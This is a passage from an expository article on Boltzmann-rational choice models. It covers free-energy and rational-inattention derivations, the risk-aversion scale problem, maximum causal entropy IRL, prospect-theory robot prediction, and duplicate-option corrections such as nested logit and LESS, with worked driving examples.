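Ortega and Braun start from an agent with a default policy P₀, which describes what she would do without any thought. Departing from this policy has a cost. They derive the cost from three requirements on the price of narrowing down a set of possibilities:

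- The price depends only on the probability of the outcome she moves to, given where she starts.
- The price of a change made in two stages is the sum of the prices of the stages.
- A less probable outcome costs more.

Only functions of the form −(1/β) log p meet all three requirements. If the driver starts with three equally likely roads, for instance, such a function assigns (1/β) log 3 to settling on one of them.

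Ortega and Braun explain the idea with a gas molecule in a box. Pushing the molecule into a fraction p of the box takes work proportional to −log p. They treat a decision as the same kind of change, since it narrows a distribution.

The agent then maximises expected reward minus the cost of departing from her default:

Σ P(a)r(a) − (1/β) Σ P(a) log(P(a)/P₀(a))

Ortega and Braun call this a difference in free energy, after the corresponding quantity in physics. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far P is from P₀. A Lagrange multiplier for the condition that probabilities add up to 1 gives the solution:

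P(a) = P₀(a) exp(βr(a)) / Σ P₀(b) exp(βr(b))

If the default P₀ gives every option equal probability, it cancels and leaves the Boltzmann rule. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses this result to justify the rule as the optimal policy for an agent who starts out indifferent and can put limited effort into finding out which actions are good.

For our driver with β = 1 and a default that makes every road equally likely, the Boltzmann probabilities give an expected reward of 2.635. Subtracting the penalty of 0.385 for departing from the default leaves 2.250. Always taking road A gives a reward of 3 but has a penalty of 1.099, which leaves 1.901. Keeping the default has no penalty and gives an expected reward of 1.667.

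The default can have a large effect. Suppose the driver habitually takes road B on 80% of evenings and each of the others on 10%. With the same rewards and β = 1, her probabilities become 0.250 for A, 0.737 for B and 0.012 for C. An observer who assumes an equal default would conclude that B is better than A by about 1.1, when it is worse by 1. He can learn only the sum of βr(a) and log P₀(a) from her choices, so he can't separate her habits from her preferences without other information.

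For a single choice, a penalty for departing from an equal default has the same effect as a bonus for variety, because with three options the divergence equals log 3 minus the entropy. For a sequence of choices, the two can lead to different behavior. At the fork described earlier, a left turn leads straight home with a reward of 3, and a right turn leads to the junction with roads A, B and C. A driver who likes variety and a driver who is penalized at each step for departing from an equal default both follow the Boltzmann rule at the junction, but they value reaching it differently. The first values it at 3.349 and turns right with probability 0.59. The second values it at 2.250, because she will have to spend effort there, and turns right with probability 0.32.

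Ortega and Braun suggest that the agent searches at random until her resources run out, and that her choices look to an observer like the solution to this maximisation problem. If she deliberately balanced reward against cost, she would have to solve a harder problem than finding the best road. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) also takes this view, and contrasts it with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's work on metareasoning, in which agents do reason about the cost of their own thinking.

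### Buying information about the rewards

Ortega and Braun's model penalises the agent according to how far its behaviour moves from its default. In economists' model of "rational inattention", the agent instead incurs a penalty for learning about rewards it doesn't know. Matějka and McKay (2015) show in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that this also leads to a form of the Boltzmann rule.

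Their agent starts with prior beliefs about the reward of each option. Before she chooses, she can investigate in any way she likes, for example by checking one option closely and ignoring the rest. Her payoff is reduced by λ for each unit of entropy that the investigation removes from her beliefs, on average. Then she takes the option that looks best. Matějka and McKay motivate this penalty by imagining that she investigates through a series of yes-or-no questions, each of which carries a penalty, since the entropy reduction is proportional to the expected number of questions.

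If an option's true reward is r(a), her probability of choosing it under the best strategy is:

P(a) = P₀(a) exp(r(a)/λ) / Σ P₀(b) exp(r(b)/λ)

This is Ortega and Braun's formula with β = 1/λ. Their model takes the default P₀ as given, whereas here P₀(a) is the probability of choosing option a, averaged over all the states of the world the agent considers possible. She optimises P₀ along with the rest of her strategy, so it depends on her beliefs and on λ.

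The plain Boltzmann rule follows when the driver's prior beliefs treat all the options alike. Suppose somebody reassigns the rewards of 3, 2 and 0 to the three roads at random every evening, and the driver knows this. With λ = 1, she takes the best road with probability 0.705. Her investigations give her 0.385 nats of information an evening, or a little over half a bit.

When the options look different beforehand, the predictions differ from those of the plain rule. Suppose road A is always worth 2, while road B is worth 3 on half of evenings and 0 on the rest. With λ = 1, the best strategy has a P₀ of 0.287 for road B. The driver takes B on 52% of the evenings when it is better and 5% of the evenings when it is worse. The plain rule with β = 1 would predict 73% and 12%. An observer who applied the plain rule to the evenings when B is better would conclude that it beats A by only 0.09, when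 the true difference is 1.

If the price of information rises above about 2.1, she stops investigating and takes road A every evening. P₀ for road B is then zero, and so is her probability of taking it, even on evenings when it is better. An option that is worse than another in every possible case also gets a probability of zero. The plain Boltzmann rule can't produce either result, because it gives every option a positive probability.

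Matějka and McKay also provide a test that doesn't require knowing the rewards or the prior beliefs. It has two conditions. Changing one option's outcome should not change the odds between two others, and if two options lead to the same outcome, the odds between them should be the same whatever that outcome is. For agents who give at least three options a positive probability, these conditions hold exactly when the formula does. They are weaker than Luce's axiom, because two options with identical outcomes can still have different probabilities if one looked better beforehand.

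The model doesn't give independent support to the exponential form, because it relies on an assumed entropy cost just as the random utility derivation relies on assumed Gumbel noise. Matějka and McKay criticise the random utility derivation because nobody has given a clear reason for choosing the Gumbel distribution, but they acknowledge that their own result depends crucially on the entropy cost. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for a given prior, other information costs can produce the choice probabilities of any random utility model with additive noise, including those that aren't logit.

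What stays fixed matters in this model too. If each unit of information reduces the driver's utility by the same amount, λ, she gathers more of it when more is at stake. In an older version of rational inattention, there is instead a fixed limit on how much information she can process. The formula still holds within any one problem, but λ is now how much she would value a slightly higher limit, which changes from one problem to the next. So an observer who estimated β on ordinary evenings can't use that estimate on an evening when she has a train to catch.

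### Why neither cost counts the steps of a search

Both models are meant to describe agents with limited resources. Ortega and Braun penalize changes in probabilities, and Matějka and McKay penalize information about rewards. Neither quantity is the same as the number of steps it takes to work out what to do, so β shouldn't be read as a measure of how much an agent thinks.

Ortega and Braun require the cost of a decision to depend only on probabilities, so it can be the same for problems that need very different amounts of search. Suppose a driver passes 20 junctions on her way home and has two choices at each, which makes 1,048,576 possible routes. If her default treats all routes equally, the cost of settling on the best one is log 1,048,576, or 13.9 nats, divided by β. If each choice adds a fixed number of minutes, whatever she does elsewhere, she can find the best route with 20 comparisons,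 one for each junction. If every route has its own travel time, unrelated to the others, she may have to check them all. The model's cost is the same in both cases, and Ortega and Braun leave its connection with the time and memory that an algorithm needs to future work.

Rational inattention has a different problem with this example. If the driver has a complete and accurate map, she has nothing left to learn about the rewards, so the model predicts that she takes the best route with no information penalty, however long a person would take to find it. A modeller could treat her unfinished calculations as uncertainty about the rewards, but the model would then penalise her for how much she learned from a calculation, not for how long it took. It also applies no penalty for choosing the best questions to ask or drawing the right conclusions from the answers.

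In some special cases, β does correspond to an amount of work. Ortega and Braun describe an agent who draws options at random and keeps the best one. If our driver draws three times from her three roads, with repeats allowed, she chooses them with probabilities 0.704, 0.259 and 0.037, almost exactly what the Boltzmann rule gives with β = 1.

The match is a coincidence, though, because this kind of search depends only on how the roads rank. If road B's reward rises from 2 to 2.9, the probabilities from three draws stay the same, but the Boltzmann probabilities change to 0.512, 0.463 and 0.025. Ortega and Braun prove that the gap between the two distributions shrinks exponentially as β and the number of draws increase together. This is weaker than it sounds, because both distributions put nearly all their probability on the best option when β and the number of draws are large.

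*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes a sampling procedure whose choices follow Ortega and Braun's formula exactly. The agent draws an option a from her default policy, accepts it with probability exp(β(r(a) − r_max)), and otherwise draws again. The expected number of draws is 1 divided by the average probability of acceptance. For our driver, this is 2.1 draws at β = 1, and it approaches 3 as β grows.

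Ortega and Braun also cite models of choice between two options in which a person gathers noisy evidence step by step until it favors one option strongly enough. They report that β is proportional to the time this takes.

In these cases each step is either a random draw or another piece of noisy evidence, and the agent makes no use of the structure of the problem. For the driver with 20 junctions, accepting only the best route would take about a million draws on average. That is a fair estimate of the work if the routes' travel times are unrelated, but it is more than 50,000 times too high if each route's time is just the sum of the minutes added at each junction. A driver who thinks three junctions ahead also needs the same number of draws, or the same amount of evidence, as one who thinks ten ahead, provided they end up with the same probabilities.

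## What happens when outcomes are uncertain?

So far, each option has had a guaranteed reward, but few real options do. A driver who speeds up at a yellow light may save a minute or get a ticket, yet the Boltzmann rule requires a single number for speeding up. A modeller can average the rewards of the possible outcomes and then take the exponential, or take the exponential of each reward and then average. Economists who study gambles usually do the first, and some methods for sequences of actions do the second, but both approaches have produced strange predictions.

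In the examples below, the agent knows the true odds. Unlike the agent in the rational inattention model, she can't investigate before she chooses. False beliefs about the odds raise further problems.

### Applying the rule to gambles

Economists call an option with uncertain outcomes a lottery. In the standard theory, called expected utility theory, each sum of money m has a utility u(m), and the value of a lottery a is its average utility, U(a) = Σ p(m)u(m), where p(m) is the probability of receiving m. An agent is risk-averse if each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. To apply the Boltzmann rule to lotteries, the modeller replaces the reward r(a) with U(a).

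Some evidence supports a random choice rule when outcomes are uncertain. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, cites several experiments in which people chose between the same two lotteries twice, minutes apart, and often switched their choice.

The most common utility functions include one with constant relative risk aversion:

u(m) = m^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ), or log m when ρ = 1

At ρ = 0 the agent cares only about the average payoff, and higher values of ρ make her more cautious. Suppose she can have $3 for certain or toss a fair coin for $10 or $1. With β = 1, the rule gives:

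| Risk aversion ρ | Certain sum she values as much as the gamble | Utility of $3 minus that of the gamble | Probability of taking the $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.50 | −2.500 | 0.076 |
| 1 | $3.16 | −0.053 | 0.487 |
| 2 | $1.82 | 0.217 | 0.554 |
| 5 | $1.19 | 0.122 | 0.530 |
| 10 | $1.08 | 0.056 | 0.514 |

The probability of choosing the safe option peaks at about 0.555, when ρ is about 2.2, and falls as ρ increases further. An agent with ρ = 10 would swap the gamble for $1.08, but the rule predicts that she gambles almost half the time, more often than an agent with ρ = 2.

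This causes two problems for an observer who wants to infer ρ. If the agent takes the $3 on 53% of occasions, her ρ could be about 1.35 or 5. If she takes it on 70% of occasions, no value of ρ fits, and the observer's best fit is 2.2, however cautious she actually is.

### Why the rule treats caution as indifference

The problem comes from the scale of utility. When ρ is large, the formula gives every sum of a dollar or more a utility close to zero, so the differences between sums are tiny and the Boltzmann rule predicts that the agent will be nearly indifferent between them. But this scale is arbitrary in expected utility theory. Multiplying every utility by 1,000 leaves an agent's preferences between lotteries unchanged, while in the Boltzmann rule it has the same effect as multiplying β by 1,000.

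The model's predictions depend even on the currency unit. If the modeller writes the payoffs in cents, the agent with ρ = 2 takes the safe option with probability 0.501 instead of 0.554.

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, show that the problem is general. Their result covers any two lotteries where less risk-averse agents prefer one and more risk-averse agents prefer the other. With either of the two common utility functions, constant relative risk aversion and constant absolute risk aversion, there is a level of risk aversion beyond which further increases raise the predicted probability of choosing the riskier lottery.

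The proof uses the fact that the utilities of both lotteries approach zero as risk aversion grows without limit, so the probability of choosing the riskier one approaches one half. At some lower level of risk aversion, the agent prefers the safer lottery, which puts that probability below one half. The probability must therefore increase with risk aversion somewhere above that level. The argument doesn't depend on Gumbel noise, so switching to probit doesn't avoid the problem.

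The problem also arises for people who are not extremely cautious. In an experiment with 253 Danish adults, one choice was between a gamble with even chances of 4,000 or 500 kroner and one with even chances of 2,250 or 1,500. For this pair, the predicted probability of choosing the riskier gamble starts to rise when ρ reaches 0.61. Apesteguia and Ballester estimate the average ρ in this group at 0.66 with the Boltzmann rule and 0.75 with a model that avoids the problem. For the most cautious fifth of the participants, the estimates are 1.47 and 1.87.

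These gaps don't by themselves show which model is right, since nobody knows the participants' true risk aversion. The estimates of β (which Apesteguia and Ballester call λ) are more informative. Under the Boltzmann rule, the estimate is 0.275 for the whole group and about 129 for the most cautious fifth. The second figure is very imprecise, but we would expect such a rise if β must compensate for shrinking utilities. When Apesteguia and Ballester fix β at the whole-group value, the rule's estimate of ρ for the most cautious fifth drops to 0.71, barely above the average.

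Wilcox found the same pattern in an experiment where 53 people each made 500 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to £150. He estimated ρ and β separately for each person, and log β rose almost linearly with ρ. He also shows that letting β grow with risk aversion in this way works for the lotteries in the experiment, but the model fails again for prizes of £100, £150 and £200. Any fixed relationship of this kind fails once the prizes are large enough.

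### Three ways to restore the order

A simple repair is to replace each lottery's utility with its certainty equivalent, the certain sum that the agent values as much as the lottery. With β = 1, the probability of taking the $3 then rises steadily with ρ, from 0.076 to 0.872 in the example. Apesteguia and Ballester confirm that this works whenever one of the options is a certain sum. It fails when both options are risky and have the same worst outcome, because a very cautious agent values both at close to that outcome.

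Wilcox's own repair, contextual utility, measures the difference between two lotteries against the range of utilities at stake:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(U(safe) − U(risky)) / (u(best) − u(worst))))

Here "best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest payoffs in either lottery, and λ plays the role of β. Multiplying all the utilities by 1,000 no longer changes the choice probabilities, and with this utility function, neither does writing the payoffs in cents. The psychological motivation comes from hearing experiments in which people confused the same tones more often when the full set of tones covered a wider range.

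For the choice between the $3 and the coin toss, the fraction in the exponent equals the position of u(3) between u(1) and u(10), on a scale from 0 to 1, minus one half. A 1964 theorem by John Pratt implies that this position rises with risk aversion. The table uses λ = 9 so that an agent with ρ = 0 behaves as she does under the plain rule.

| Risk aversion ρ | Position of u(3) between u(1) and u(10) | Plain rule | Contextual utility | Noise in ρ |
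|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.487 | 0.449 | 0.480 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.554 | 0.897 | 0.715 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.530 | 0.988 | 0.981 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.514 | 0.989 | over 0.999 |

Suppose two lotteries have the same three possible payoffs and the same average, but one is a more spread-out version of the other. Wilcox proves that under contextual utility, if two agents have the same λ, the more risk-averse one is always more likely to choose the less spread-out lottery. He also reports that contextual utility predicted choices better than competing models in a well-known experimental dataset.

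The guarantee doesn't extend to lotteries with more payoffs. Apesteguia and Ballester give a counterexample with five payoffs, where the probability of choosing the riskier lottery is higher at ρ = 0.9 than at ρ = 0.7. With λ = 9, it rises from 0.302 to 0.335.

Contextual utility also makes choices depend on outcomes that hardly matter. Suppose the coin toss gains a one-in-a-million chance of paying $1,000 instead of $10. This adds a tenth of a cent to its average payoff but widens the range from $9 to $999. An agent with ρ = 0, who used to take the $3 on 8% of occasions, now takes it on 49%. People may well pay less attention to small differences when large sums are possible, but it is hard to believe that such a remote chance would have this effect.

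Apesteguia and Ballester prefer to put the noise in ρ itself. In their "random parameter" model, the agent's risk aversion varies between occasions, and each time she takes the lottery that is best for her at that moment. In the example, she takes the $3 whenever her ρ at that moment is above 1.08. The last column of the table shows the result if ρ follows a logistic distribution with a scale of 1. For any pair of lotteries that bold and cautious agents rank differently, a higher average ρ can only make her more likely to take the one that cautious agents prefer.

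The randomness now comes from the agent's risk aversion, and she always chooses the lottery she prefers at that moment. If every level of risk aversion favors the same lottery, she chooses it every time. People sometimes choose a lottery that is worse in every respect, so Apesteguia and Ballester add a small probability that the agent picks the wrong option by accident.

### When luck looks like a choice

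The opposite order, with the exponential first, comes up when the rule applies to whole trajectories. If chance plays a part, a trajectory contains the driver's luck as well as her choices. A common extension of the maximum-entropy method of 2008 multiplies the exponential by the probability of the chance events:

P(ξ) ∝ p(ξ) exp(βR(ξ))

Here R(ξ) is the total reward of the trajectory ξ, and p(ξ) is the probability of the chance events along it, given her actions.

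Suppose one road home has a guaranteed reward of 1. A second has a reward of 3 if traffic is light and −2 if it is heavy, and both are equally likely. The second road's average reward is 0.5, so with β = 1 a driver who compares averages takes it with probability 0.38. The trajectory version weights each outcome by its probability times e^reward. The first road's only outcome has a weight of e^1 = 2.72, and the second road's two outcomes have weights of 0.5 × e^3 = 10.04 and 0.5 × e^−2 = 0.07. The driver then takes the second road with probability (10.04 + 0.07) / 12.83 = 0.79.

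The distribution also implies that when she takes the second road, she finds light traffic 99% of the time, although the true chance is 50%. It weights chance outcomes by their reward, just as it weights her decisions, so it overstates the probability of good outcomes. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the general objection that if a chance event has probability ε, no way of acting can make trajectories containing it more likely than ε. The trajectory formula can still give them a probability close to 1 if their reward is high enough.

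In the trajectory version, raising β makes the driver more reckless, even though a higher β is meant to represent a more rational agent. At β = 3, the driver takes the second road with probability 0.995, compared with 0.18 for a driver who compares averages.

Reward inference goes wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose the driver really compares average rewards with β = 1, and so takes the certain road on 62% of evenings. An observer who uses the trajectory version and knows the rewards of the second road will conclude that the certain road is worth 2.8 to her, when it is worth 1. The observer expected her to gamble, so he attributes her choices to a strong preference for the certain road.

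Some papers leave out p(ξ). *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) defines Boltzmann rationality using only the exponential of the reward, which would give the second road a probability of 0.88. Without p(ξ), the number of possible outcomes also affects the result. If one road has a certain reward of 1 and another has ten equally likely outcomes, each with a reward of 1, the formula gives the road with ten outcomes a probability of 10/11.

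Laidlaw and Dragan also write that the maximum-entropy policy produces this distribution. That is true when actions determine outcomes but not in general, since no policy can change the traffic. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) likewise presents the trajectory formula and the equations that correct it as if they were the same model. The distinction still matters, because the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still includes a trajectory formula for random environments.

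### Maximum causal entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, provided the standard correction. They still look for the most spread-out behavior that fits what the observer knows, but they change the measure of spread. Causal entropy adds up the uncertainty of each action given only the states and actions that came before it:

H = Σ H(a_t | s_1, …, s_t, a_1, …, a_(t−1))

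The sum runs over the time steps t, where s_t is the state and a_t the action. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that this definition stops an action from depending on states the agent hasn't reached yet. It also removes the bonus that ordinary entropy gives for randomness in the environment, which would draw the agent towards unpredictable places.

Maximising causal entropy while matching the expected features of the demonstrations leads to the "soft Bellman equations". With β = 1 they are:

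Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The first equation gives the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discount factor γ times the average value of the states s′ it may lead to. The second gives the value of a state as the logarithm of a sum over the actions available there. The third is the Boltzmann rule, since exp(V(s)) equals the sum in that rule's denominator. The ordinary Bellman equations for an optimal agent use a maximum over actions instead of the logarithm of a sum.

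The earlier junction, where roads A, B and C have rewards of 3, 2 and 0, has a value of log(e^3 + e^2 + e^0) = 3.349. Suppose the driver can either take a direct road with a reward of 2 or try to reach the junction by a bridge that is open half the time. When the bridge is closed, a diversion takes her to road C, with a reward of 0. The bridge route is worth 0.5 × 3.349 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.675, so she takes it with probability 0.42.

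In the trajectory version, the bridge route is worth log(0.5 × e^3.349 + 0.5 × e^0) = 2.69, and the probability rises to 0.67. The two versions treat her later choices the same way and differ only at the bridge, where the first version averages the values and the trajectory version takes the logarithm of the average of their exponentials. The trajectory version's result is never lower, and it is higher whenever chance affects the value.

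According to *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), the trajectory agent assumes that it has some limited influence over its environment. If the modeller fixes the true probabilities of chance events and lets only the policy vary, the agent goes back to averaging over chance outcomes and is no longer optimistic about them.

The correction makes the agent risk-neutral in reward, but most people are not risk-neutral about money. A modeller can make the agent cautious by using a concave utility function, as with the lotteries. To make the agent cautious about a whole day's earnings, the modeller must also include the amount earned so far in the description of each state, because the utility of a total isn't the sum of the utilities of its parts.

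### What people do when robots have to predict them

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) tested whether robots predict people better when the robots allow for people's attitudes to risk. Both models use the Boltzmann rule. The "noisy rational" model puts the average reward in the exponent. The "risk-aware" model instead uses cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed to describe how people choose between gambles.

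Prospect theory changes the rewards and the probabilities. A gain of R counts as R^α, with α between 0 and 1, and a similar curve applies to losses, multiplied by a factor that can make them loom larger than gains. A probability p of a gain counts as:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

A person with γ = 0.6 weights a 5% chance as if it were 13% and a 95% chance as if it were 78%, and so overweights small chances and underweights large ones. This γ is unrelated to the discount factor.

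In an online study, 30 people imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. They would get a $500 ticket if they ran a red light and a late-return fine if they stopped. The light turned red either 5% or 95% of the time. Participants knew the exact odds, saw how other drivers had fared, or knew nothing about the odds, and they had either eight seconds or as long as they liked to decide. In every version, most chose to stop, even when the light rarely turned red and speeding up had the higher average payoff.

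Kwon and colleagues measured error as the logarithm of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and actual choices, so lower numbers are better. The risk-aware model averaged −5.7 and the noisy rational model −3.3. This advantage came entirely from the version of the task in which the light rarely turned red. When the light usually turned red, stopping also had the higher average payoff, and the two models did about equally well.

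The second task was to build a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain, while an unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, for an average of 21. Most of the 50 people who answered online preferred the stable tower. The risk-aware model had a lower error score (−8.7) than the noisy rational model (−1.3).

These scores make the difference look larger than it is. Kwon and colleagues fitted and tested the models on the same answers, which come down to one number per question, the share of people who chose each option. The noisy rational model can't predict that more than 50% of people will choose the stable tower, whatever the value of β. The risk-aware model has five extra parameters and can match almost any share. Judging by their degrees of freedom (29 for the 50 people online), the significance tests also seem to compare 30 sampled sets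 of model parameters, not individual people.

Two smaller experiments provide better evidence. In the first, ten people built towers with a real robot arm. They chose the stable tower in 75% of trials, so the noisy rational robot often reached for the cup they wanted. With the risk-aware robot, they finished sooner and the arm traveled a shorter distance, although the difference in distance was not quite statistically significant on a two-sided test.

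In the second study, 17 people each played two maze games, and Kwon and colleagues fitted the models to one game and tested them on the other. The risk-aware model made more accurate predictions. Twelve of the 17 people chose a 5% chance of 25 points over a certain 2 points, although the gamble is worth only 1.25 points on average. Probability weighting can explain this choice, because someone who treats a 5% chance as about 13% would value the gamble at about 3.4 points.

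The same weighting makes the tower result harder to explain. With γ = 0.6, a 20% chance of success counts as 26%, which makes the unstable tower more attractive. The model then predicts a preference for the stable tower only if α is below about 0.81, which means that 105 points feel worth much less than five times as much as 20 points.

Kwon and colleagues call choosing the stable tower suboptimal because it earns fewer points on average, but it isn't a mistake for someone who values the first 20 points more than the next 85. The plain Boltzmann rule with a concave utility function can also predict this choice. In the driving study, people may have stopped because they dislike running red lights, a motive that the fines don't capture. The noisy rational model failed in these cases because it used average points or dollars as the reward, an assumption separate from the Boltzmann rule.

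Another possibility is that people want to randomise, like the driver who enjoys variety. *Deliberately Stochastic* (2018) argues that random choice may have the same source as the tower builders' bias towards certainty. In some models of choice under risk, a person can prefer a mixture of two equally good lotteries to either one alone.

Combining prospect theory with the Boltzmann rule also brings back the problem of scale, and Apesteguia and Ballester show that distorting the probabilities doesn't remove it. In the tower task, with β = 1 and undistorted probabilities, the predicted share for the stable tower is 27% when α is 1. It rises to 95% when α is 0.7, then falls to 74% when α is 0.1, even though a lower α means a stronger preference for the certain 20 points. A robot could still predict the next tower well with the fitted values, but its designers couldn't read α as a measure of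 how cautious its partner is.

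## What happens when options are alike or the assumed options are wrong?

The Boltzmann rule's predictions depend on which options the modeller lists. In the examples so far, the list has mostly been correct, and its options have been clearly different from one another. The predictions can be badly wrong if the list contains near-copies or doesn't match the options the agent considered.

### Red bus, blue bus

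The economist Gérard Debreu raised the problem of near-copies in his 1960 review of the book in which Luce set out his axiom. Debreu's example was a choice between a Debussy quartet and a Beethoven symphony, with the symphony available under two different conductors. The usual version today involves buses. Bierlaire's *Nested logit* describes commuters who can travel by car or bus, take equally long either way, and care only about travel time. The Boltzmann rule predicts that half of them drive.

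Now suppose the bus company paints half its buses red and leaves the rest blue. If the modeller lists the two colours separately, the model has three options with equal rewards, and the predicted share of car drivers falls from one half to one third, even though nobody's journey has changed. Debreu's critique, as Blavatskyy (2023) summarises it, is that the car should keep its share while the red bus takes half of the blue bus's passengers.

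The rule can't give that answer because of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The odds of car against blue bus are 1 to 1 when those are the only options, so they must stay 1 to 1 when the red bus is added. The same is true of car against red bus, so each of the three options must have a probability of one third.

A higher β doesn't help, because options with equal rewards get equal probabilities at any β. Together, n copies of an option have the same probability as a single option whose reward is higher by log(n)/β. If a map shows the two lanes of road A as separate roads, our driver's predicted probability of taking road A rises from 0.705 to 0.827 at β = 1.

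Duplicate options also distort reward inference. Suppose half the commuters drive and a quarter take each colour of bus. An observer who applies the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 will conclude that the car is better than either bus by log 2, or about 0.69, although the commuters are indifferent between driving and taking the bus.

### Grouping the copies

The random utility derivation gives each option independent noise, which makes little sense for the two buses. If a commuter favors the blue bus this morning because she wants to read, she has the same reason to favor the red one. If the noise on the two buses is identical, the red bus beats the car only on mornings when the blue bus does too, so commuters still choose the car half the time.

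Nested logit is a simple way to build in such correlation. The modeller puts similar options in a group, or nest, and the commuter chooses first between the car and the nest, then within the nest. EPFL's *Nested logit models*, lecture slides from a Swiss university, set the value of the nest equal to the expected value of its best member:

V(bus) = (1/μ_b) log(exp(μ_b V(blue)) + exp(μ_b V(red)))

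Here μ_b plays the role of β within the nest. If μ plays that role in the choice between car and bus, the probability of driving is:

P(car) = 1 / (1 + 2^(μ/μ_b))

When μ_b equals μ, the noise on the two buses is independent and the car's share is one third. As μ_b grows, the noise that separates the two buses shrinks, and the share approaches one half. In an exercise from EPFL, students assume a 95% correlation between the noise on the two buses. In this model the correlation equals 1 − (μ/μ_b)², so μ/μ_b is 0.224 and 46% of commuters drive. If the correlation were 50%, the car's share would be 38%.

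Nested logit requires the modeller to decide in advance which options belong together. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, try to recover the groups from the choices themselves. In their "attribute rule", a person first picks an attribute, such as "bus", and then picks among the options that have it:

P(a) = Σ [w(x) / Σ w(y)] × [η(x, a) / Σ η(x, b)]

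The outer sum runs over the attributes x of option a. The value w(x) measures how desirable an attribute is, and the sum below it covers every attribute y that any available option has. The intensity η(x, a) measures how strongly option a has attribute x, and in simple cases it is 0 or 1. The last sum covers all available options b.

Suppose people choose a bus over a train 60% of the time, whatever the bus's colour. We can represent this by giving the bus attribute a value of 3 and the train attribute a value of 2. If people can choose between the train and buses in three colours, the attribute rule gives each colour 20% and the train 40%. A Boltzmann rule fitted to the same pairwise choices would cut the train's share to 2/11, or 18%.

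The attribute rule also handles options that overlap only in part. Gul and colleagues imagine a traveller who is indifferent between two destinations and doesn't care which airline she uses. One large airline flies to both places, and two smaller ones fly to one each. When only one small airline is available alongside the large one, she chooses the large one 3/4 of the time. When both are available, she chooses the large one 1/2 of the time, while Luce's formula, fitted to the two-airline choices, predicts 3/5.

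Gul and colleagues call two options duplicates if swapping one for the other leaves the probabilities of all other options unchanged. Red and blue buses therefore aren't duplicates for someone who cares about colour. But recovering a unique set of attributes requires a very rich supply of options, including several that have only one attribute each. They acknowledge that this is an idealisation.

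### Why trajectories make the problem worse

A path across a room has endless near-copies, each shifted by a few millimetres. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) point out that some paths have many more near-copies than others. A path that squeezes between two obstacles has few, while a path across open floor has many. When applied to whole trajectories, the Boltzmann rule therefore favours the open floor, just as it favoured the right turn in the fork example.

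Their model, LESS (for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections"), divides each trajectory's weight by its total similarity to all the trajectories, including itself:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / ∫ s(ξ, ξ′) dξ′

The similarity s(ξ, ξ′) is highest when two trajectories have the same features, such as the same distance from an obstacle, and falls along a bell curve as the features diverge. The width of the curve, σ, sets how much two trajectories can differ and still count as alike. Bobu and colleagues choose σ to fit a sample of trajectories, but their printed formula includes each trajectory's similarity to itself, which grows without limit as σ shrinks. Applied as printed, the formula would shrink σ to zero, and LESS would reduce to the Boltzmann rule unless some trajectories had exactly the same features.

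Suppose one path goes left around an obstacle, three go right, and all four are equally good. The Boltzmann rule gives the left path a probability of 0.25. If the three right-hand paths have identical features, LESS gives each of them a third of the left path's weight, so the left path's probability is 0.5. If each right-hand path is half as similar to each of the other two as to itself, the left path's probability is 0.4.

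Near-copies also affect how much an observer learns from a choice. Suppose the observer thinks a person is equally likely to value the left-hand path 1 more or 1 less than each of three similar right-hand paths. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, seeing her go left raises the probability that she prefers the left to 0.81, but seeing her take a right-hand path raises the probability that she prefers the right to only 0.63. If the right-hand paths count as one option, both probabilities are 0.73. Bobu and colleagues call these errors over-learning and under-learning.

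Bobu and colleagues tested their model, LESS, on people by recruiting 80 participants online and excluding three who failed an attention check. In the control trial, people chose between two equally short paths around an obstacle, one on each side, and 47.5% went left. A separate group of 37 saw the same paths plus two more on the right, similar to the first and just as short, and 41% went left. Given the control result, the Boltzmann rule predicts 23% for this group, because it keeps the odds of left against each right-hand path at 0.905 to 1 and there are now three such paths. LESS predicts 47.5%, because Bobu and colleagues treated the three right-hand paths as completely alike.

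Their statistical test rejects the Boltzmann prediction (p < 0.05) but not the LESS prediction (p = 0.4). The test treats the control figure of 47.5% as exact, although it comes from only 40 people. Allowing for chance in both groups raises the p-value for the Boltzmann prediction to about 0.08. The result still favors LESS, but more weakly. People may have seen the right-hand paths as similar but not identical, which would explain a share between the two predictions. Neither model predicted that participants would prefer one of the three right-hand paths to the other two.

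Bobu and colleagues then compared the two models in simulated reward inference, using 1,200 sets of demonstrations generated by each. Each model inferred rewards better from demonstrations it had generated itself. LESS is therefore better for inferring people's rewards if they choose as it describes, and the evidence that they do comes from the online study.

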